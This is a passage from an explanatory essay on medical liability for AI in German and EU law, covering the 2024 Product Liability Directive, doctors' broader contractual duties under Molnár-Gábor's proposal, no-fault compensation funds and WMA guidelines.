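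Her conclusion is less convincing as a general statement about legal rights. The patient with the bleeding mole has a good claim, and the patient with the pump has at least a reasonable one. The patient whose melanoma looked harmless might have received no compensation even if a careful dermatologist had missed it without a computer. AI adds the possibility that the cause lies in software that neither the patient nor the doctor can examine, or in behaviour that the software learned after sale.

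### What changes on 9 December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, deals with both problems. EU countries must apply it from 9 December 2026, and it covers products that go on the market after 8 December. *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (Amtsblatt der Europäischen Union, 2026) corrected this cutoff by one day. In Germany, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Hausding, 2026) announced the Bundestag's vote for 8 October. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the Bundestag passed the law that month and that it applies from 9 December.

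The following comparison uses the government's draft of February 2026, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

| Question | Product Liability Act in 2020 | Government draft of the new Act |
|---|---|---|
| Is software a product? | Disputed for software without a physical device | Yes, including cloud software, but not non-commercial open-source software |
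| At what time must the product be safe? | When it goes on the market | When the manufacturer's control ends, if it keeps control after sale |
| Can the manufacturer argue that the defect arose after sale? | Yes | Not if it still had control and the defect comes from software or a missing safety update |
| Does the development-risk defence exist? | Yes, judged by knowledge at the time of sale | Yes, judged by knowledge when control ends |
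| Can the patient obtain internal evidence? | Only to a limited extent | Yes, by court order if the claim is plausible |
| Is there an overall cap for personal injury? | €85 million for the same defect | No |

A manufacturer keeps control as long as it can supply updates, even if it never does. Most manufacturers of connected medical devices will meet that condition. The draft also requires courts to consider a product's ability to learn when they decide whether it is defective.

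A patient can obtain disclosure only from the defendant, and only after suing and supporting the claim with facts and evidence. The court must also protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer disobeys a disclosure order, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that type of injury, or if an obvious malfunction during normal use caused the harm. If the product is defective and the injury is typical of the defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

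In especially complex cases, a patient who still faces excessive difficulty proving the claim after disclosure only has to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. This is considerably easier than meeting the normal standard of proof.

Wagner supports keeping the development-risk defence. He argues that it has caused no significant gaps, and that the Directive allows Germany to remove it only for certain categories of product and for reasons of public interest. German law already excludes the defence for genetically modified products because their risks are especially hard to foresee. Wagner sees no reason to extend that exclusion, though the risks of software that learns are arguably also especially hard to foresee. Manufacturers of medicines, too, can be liable for harmful effects that nobody could have discovered when the medicine went on sale.

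### The pump under the new rules

Suppose the manufacturer sells the same pump in January 2027 and can update it over the internet. A year later, the pump gives the patient too much insulin.

The manufacturer can no longer escape liability by arguing that the dosing rule developed after sale, because it kept control and the defect comes from software. It can still use the development-risk defence, but the court would look at what experts could have known a year later, with data from pumps already in use. The patient can ask for the dosing logs and the record of changes to the rule. If the pump kept giving insulin although its sensor showed low blood sugar, the court might well treat this as an obvious malfunction. Dangerously low blood sugar is also a typical result of too much insulin, which would help the patient prove causation.

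The patient would therefore probably win, unless something else, such as a missed meal, explained the low blood sugar. The court could reduce the damages if the patient had ignored an alarm. If the doctor had also been careless, that would not reduce the damages. The patient could claim the full amount from either the doctor or the manufacturer, who would have to divide it between themselves.

The case would be harder if the pump could learn but the manufacturer could not update it. The manufacturer would have no control over the pump after selling it, so it could again argue that the defect arose later. The patient would have to argue that the ability to learn a dangerous rule was itself a defect.

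The old law will also remain relevant for years, because it continues to apply to products already on the market by 8 December 2026. A pump sold in November 2026 may still be in use in 2030. The new law may nevertheless apply to some of these older products, because a substantially modified product can count as new, and the Bundesregierung accepts in its explanatory notes that continuous learning can amount to a substantial modification. Courts will have to decide when it does.

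### What the reform leaves open

The patient with the harmless-looking melanoma gains less. The program now clearly counts as a product, and the court can order the manufacturer to disclose its test results. If the results show that the program worked as well as people could expect, the patient still has no claim. A better program on the market does not by itself make the older one defective.

A manufacturer could also argue that when its program wrongly classifies a mole as benign, the result is only information and not a defective product, but this argument should probably fail. In the *Krone* case, the Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not liable as the manufacturer of a defective product for printing advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. Wagner thinks the same applies to a chatbot that gives grossly wrong medical advice, because the new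 Directive also excludes information. But the Directive expressly treats AI systems as products, and if the argument succeeded, the manufacturer of a medical program whose only purpose is to classify moles would have almost no liability for classifying them badly.

Under the Bundesregierung's draft, a hospital itself counts as a manufacturer if it develops its own program and uses it on patients. The same applies if it substantially changes a bought program without the original manufacturer's consent and puts it back into use.

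The Directive changes little, however, for ordinary claims against doctors. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive. It would have given people access to evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, a presumption of causation in fault-based claims, including claims against those who use AI. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Wagner approves of the withdrawal because he thinks ordinary tort law is the right way to deal with many of the harms that product liability does not cover. A patient's claim against the doctor therefore still depends on § 630h BGB and the rules that existed when Molnár-Gábor wrote.

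### What manufacturers and surgeons think

The medical-device industry has generally argued that existing liability law is sufficient for AI. The argument has some merit, because producer's liability is flexible and the BGH has interpreted the development-risk defence narrowly. But these rules help only patients who can find out what went wrong inside the software. *Reform des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a talk by the German medical technology association BVMed, lists disclosure, the new presumptions and the end of the liability cap among the reform's main changes.

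The Federation of German Industries (BDI, 2026) complains that the reform upsets a balanced system at industry's expense and invites abusive claims. It wants courts to interpret the new rules narrowly and protect trade secrets better. Disclosure can be expensive for a manufacturer that did nothing wrong. But if many more claims succeed because proof is easier, that would suggest the old system was not so well balanced for patients.

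Surgeons seem to expect responsibility to stay with them. For *Surgeons' Perspectives on Liability for the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, Duffourc, Møllebæk and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups with 18 surgeons, 11 from the EU and seven from the United States. The surgeons saw potential benefits in AI and accepted responsibility for using it, but doubted that manufacturers would be liable. They also thought AI might change the standard of care, and stressed the importance of informing patients and obtaining consent.

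Eighteen volunteers cannot represent the profession. Surgeons are in the room when something goes wrong, so they may feel more responsible than a doctor who prescribes a pump for use at home. A surgeon's willingness to accept responsibility for an AI error also does not give the patient a right to compensation, because under German law the patient still has to establish a breach of duty.

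## What does Molnár-Gábor propose, and how was the chapter received?

Molnár-Gábor proposes that when a doctor uses AI, lawyers should start by treating the doctor-patient relationship as an obligation in the broad sense, a German legal term that covers everything the two owe each other. In the narrow sense, an obligation is a single claim, such as a customer's right to have a room painted. In the broad sense, it also includes the painter's duty to keep paint off the piano and the customer's duty to mention a loose floorboard.

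In her abstract, she says this can clarify the role of doctors, help determine their duties in a "sustainable and patient-friendly" way, and reinforce their existing standing in ethics and law. She lists no specific duties there and does not promise that more patients will receive compensation. Only the last nine of her 116 notes seem to concern the proposal, so she probably outlines it rather than developing it in detail.

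Those notes rely on three provisions of the BGB:

- Under § 241, one party can demand performance from the other, and each may also have to respect the other's rights and interests.
- Under § 311(1), people normally need a contract to create an obligation by agreement.
- Under § 630c, doctor and patient should work together, and the doctor must explain everything important to the treatment, at the start and, where necessary, later on.

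Every German contract already creates an obligation in the broad sense, so courts could apply the idea to medical AI without new legislation. But the idea only helps if lawyers can say which duties follow from it.

### Which duties could follow?

Suppose a skin-diagnosis program rates a dark-skinned patient's mole as harmless in March, and the dermatologist examines it carefully and agrees. In June, the manufacturer warns that a recent update made the program miss melanomas on dark skin. The patient has no further appointment. The dermatologist's duty ended in March if it was only to perform a competent examination, but a dermatologist who must also protect the patient's health should call the patient back.

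This is probably the best case for the proposal. Only the dermatologist can pass the manufacturer's warning on to the patient, because the manufacturer does not know the patient's name. Sending a letter is also a small burden compared with the harm an untreated melanoma can do. The BGH has already come close to recognising such a duty. In June 2018, it held that a doctor who receives a letter with alarming findings must make sure the patient learns of them, even if the letter arrives after the treatment contract has ended.

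The duty to inform under § 630c is separate from the duty to obtain informed consent. A doctor who prescribes a learning insulin pump has to explain its risks before the patient agrees to it. Under § 630c, the doctor should also explain how to use it safely, for example which readings are alarming and when to switch it off. In court, the doctor has to prove that the patient received the information needed for consent (§ 630h(2)), but a patient who complains about missing safety advice generally has to prove that the doctor left it out.

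§ 630c also requires doctors to disclose circumstances that suggest a treatment error, if the patient asks or if disclosure is necessary to prevent danger to health. A wrong result from a properly used program may not be a treatment error, but the general duty in § 241 to respect the patient's interests could still require doctors to disclose it.

Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke later gave an example of how patients could be kept informed during treatment, although they were discussing data protection. A patient can hardly agree in advance to everything a learning system will do with health data, because nobody knows what that will be. With "dynamic consent", the patient would receive new information and decide again as treatment goes on. They acknowledge that this would be technically demanding, and that a system may be unable to delete data it has already learned from.

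Patients have duties too, such as reporting the pump's alarms and following instructions, so reading the relationship broadly does not always favour them.

### Does the proposal burden the wrong party?

The manufacturer designs the program but has no duties under the treatment contract. § 311(3) BGB can impose duties of protection on an outsider who strongly influences a contract by claiming special trust, but Molnár-Gábor's notes cite only § 311(1). Ordinary advertising for a medical device would hardly be enough to create such duties.

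Her own forecast strengthens this objection, because her remedy concentrates on the doctor while she expects liability to "tend to concentrate on the producer" as AI systems become more independent. She also sees difficulties in establishing the producer's liability. Brigante (2021) quotes this passage from the body of her chapter in a review of the whole book in the *European Review of Digital Administration & Law*.

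Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, warn that doctors could become "liability sponges", who absorb the blame for a machine's mistakes and shield manufacturers and hospitals. They imagine a clinic that buys a program said to outperform doctors. Its doctors now only check the program's results, and the clinic gives them more patients because checking takes less time. The doctors soon approve almost everything, though every decision still formally counts as supervised by a human.

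The proposal handles that case well because the patient's contract is usually with the hospital, so the hospital owes the duties of protection. A hospital that gives its doctors two minutes for each result has failed to respect the patient's interests, even if no individual doctor was careless. Hospitals, unlike patients, can also negotiate with manufacturers. The maker of the eye-screening program IDx-DR carries malpractice insurance for it and accepts liability for injuries the program causes.

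The answer is less convincing for a dermatologist in private practice, who contracts with the patient personally and has little bargaining power. The law would have to limit that dermatologist's duties to things a doctor can do, such as keeping records and acting on warnings, which would exclude finding flaws in the software.

### What if nobody was at fault?

Vidalis (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Biomedicine*, thinks a doctor meets the essential requirements by using a system supported by evidence, explaining its benefits and risks, and obtaining consent. He calls the quality of the information given to the patient the legal guarantee. But it mainly protects the doctor, because a patient who was properly informed and competently treated has no claim against the doctor if the program is wrong, however clear the doctor's duties are.

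In Molnár-Gábor's defence, clear duties can help the patient find out whether someone else is liable. If a dermatologist records the program's version and result, and tells the patient when the result turns out to be wrong, the patient can much more easily obtain the manufacturer's evidence under the new product liability rules.

However carefully lawyers define the doctor's role, this remedy still leaves the patient uncompensated when the melanoma looked harmless and the program had no defect. It therefore addresses only part of Molnár-Gábor's complaint about AI-specific harm.

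### A compensation fund

Another possibility is to spread the loss through a fund for patients harmed by wrong advice from AI, as Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) suggest in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. The patient would have to show only that the outcome was unexpected and harmful. Nobody would need to find out why the program failed or whether the doctor should have noticed.

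They argue that accurate AI makes the existing liability system worse for the patients the AI still harms. If doctors follow a program that is more accurate than they are, fewer patients should suffer errors. But it also becomes harder to call a doctor negligent for following the program, so each injured patient is less likely to receive compensation.

Comparing the program with its competitors does not solve this. Holm and his co-authors imagine two programs that each identify 97 out of 100 patients with a dangerous cancer. The programs work differently, so they may miss different patients. If one program misses a cancer that the other would have caught, that does not show that it was defective.

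The state, the manufacturers or both could pay into the fund. The fund could take over patients' claims and recover money from a manufacturer whose design was at fault, so manufacturers would still have some incentive to make programs safer. If a doctor had clearly breached a duty, the fund's staff might advise the patient to sue for negligence instead.

New Zealand has had a much broader scheme since 1974. It covers all personal injuries, and people who receive its benefits cannot sue for damages. From 1992, patients injured by treatment had to show a medical error, but a reform in 2005 removed that requirement. They now have to show that the injury was not a necessary part or ordinary consequence of the treatment. General taxation and a levy on earners pay for these claims. The reforms gave more patients access to compensation but raised its cost, and cost is the usual reason other countries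 reject such schemes.

It can also be hard to decide what counts as unexpected. *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* raises this problem for systems whose behaviour is unpredictable by design. The skin program presents the opposite difficulty, because a missed melanoma is unfortunate but not very surprising if the manufacturer states how many the program misses. Holm and colleagues would probably still compensate the patient, since they treat a harmful AI error as meeting both conditions.

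The fund would then compensate this patient, but not a patient whose careful dermatologist, working without AI, missed a melanoma that looked just as harmless. Treating the two patients so differently is hard to justify. Holm and his co-authors would welcome a gradual move to no-fault compensation for all medical errors, which would remove the difference but cost far more. Their proposal covers only AI that advises health professionals, so the patient with the insulin pump would need a different scheme.

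A fund pays after the harm has happened, and it would not require the dermatologist to call back the patient with dark skin. There is a reasonable case for both the fund and Molnár-Gábor's broader duties.

### Who should write the rules?

Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke returned to the doctor's role in 2022, this time looking at international guidelines. They found that existing recommendations either addressed healthcare in general or covered individual topics such as telemedicine, and that none guided doctors through the whole of treatment. They feared that this would leave doctors uncertain, lead them to handle the same problem differently and discourage innovation. Common guidelines would also make it easier to use and certify AI systems across borders.

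Molnár-Gábor wants the World Medical Association (WMA) to write these guidelines. National medical associations founded it in 1947, after the Nuremberg trials had dealt with the crimes of German doctors under the Nazis. UNESCO and the World Health Organization (WHO) have a stronger position in international law, because states created them and their declarations count as "soft law". Soft law does not bind states directly, but it can influence treaties, courts and later legislation. The WMA is a private federation, and its declarations do not count as soft law.

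Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke nevertheless prefer the WMA because its decisions reach doctors faster. In Germany, they do so through the professional codes that bind every doctor. The German model code already begins with the WMA's Declaration of Geneva, a modern version of the Hippocratic Oath. Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke describe a similar link between the WMA and the professional rules in Spain.

They also criticise UNESCO's procedure, in which a committee of government representatives revises the reports of the organisation's bioethics experts. Only 36 states, about a fifth of the members, sit on that committee at one time, and Western Europe and North America have somewhat more seats than their number of member states would justify.

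The WMA hardly looks more representative, and Molnár-Gábor and Giesecke are frank about this:

- Its Council and committees do most of the work, without much transparency. When they wrote, nine of the 27 Council members came from Asia and one from Africa.
- Each national association has one vote in the General Assembly, plus another for every 10,000 members whose fees it has paid. Richer associations can therefore gain more influence.
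- Doctors in most countries do not have to join their national association, so it may not represent all of them.
- The WMA does not automatically consult other professions, and its guidelines mainly follow European and American medical ethics.

They recommend listening more to members from other regions and consulting organisations such as the International Council of Nurses, but do not suggest giving patients a say. This is surprising, given Molnár-Gábor's call for "patient-friendly" duties and the obvious interest a federation of doctors has in how much doctors must do and what they can be blamed for.

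A WMA guideline could still supply some of the detail missing from the 2020 proposal, for example by stating when doctors must call patients back after a software warning. A doctor who ignored the guideline could face proceedings before a professional court. The patient would not receive damages automatically, but could use it as evidence of what a competent doctor should have done.

### Reception

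Brigante gives the chapter one paragraph and mostly quotes from it. He notes Molnár-Gábor's concern that AI can empower patients but also restrict their self-determination. He thinks the chapter draws attention to the most sensitive issues without reaching definitive conclusions, which he considers impossible at this stage. He does not mention the obligation in the broad sense. Timo Rademacher, who co-edited the book, is also an associate editor of the journal that published the review.

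The publisher's page for Wischmeyer and Rademacher's book lists 157 citations and about 94,000 accesses. These figures cover all 16 chapters, so they do not show how many people cited or read Molnár-Gábor's.

Her chapter seems to have drawn little direct response. Neither Vidalis nor Giorgetti and colleagues cite it, though they address much the same question. Molnár-Gábor's own 2022 chapter with Giesecke does not mention it in its 140 notes. None of these works disputes or develops the proposal. One reason may be that the proposal depends on a distinction in German contract law, while much of the English-language debate is about negligence and defective products.
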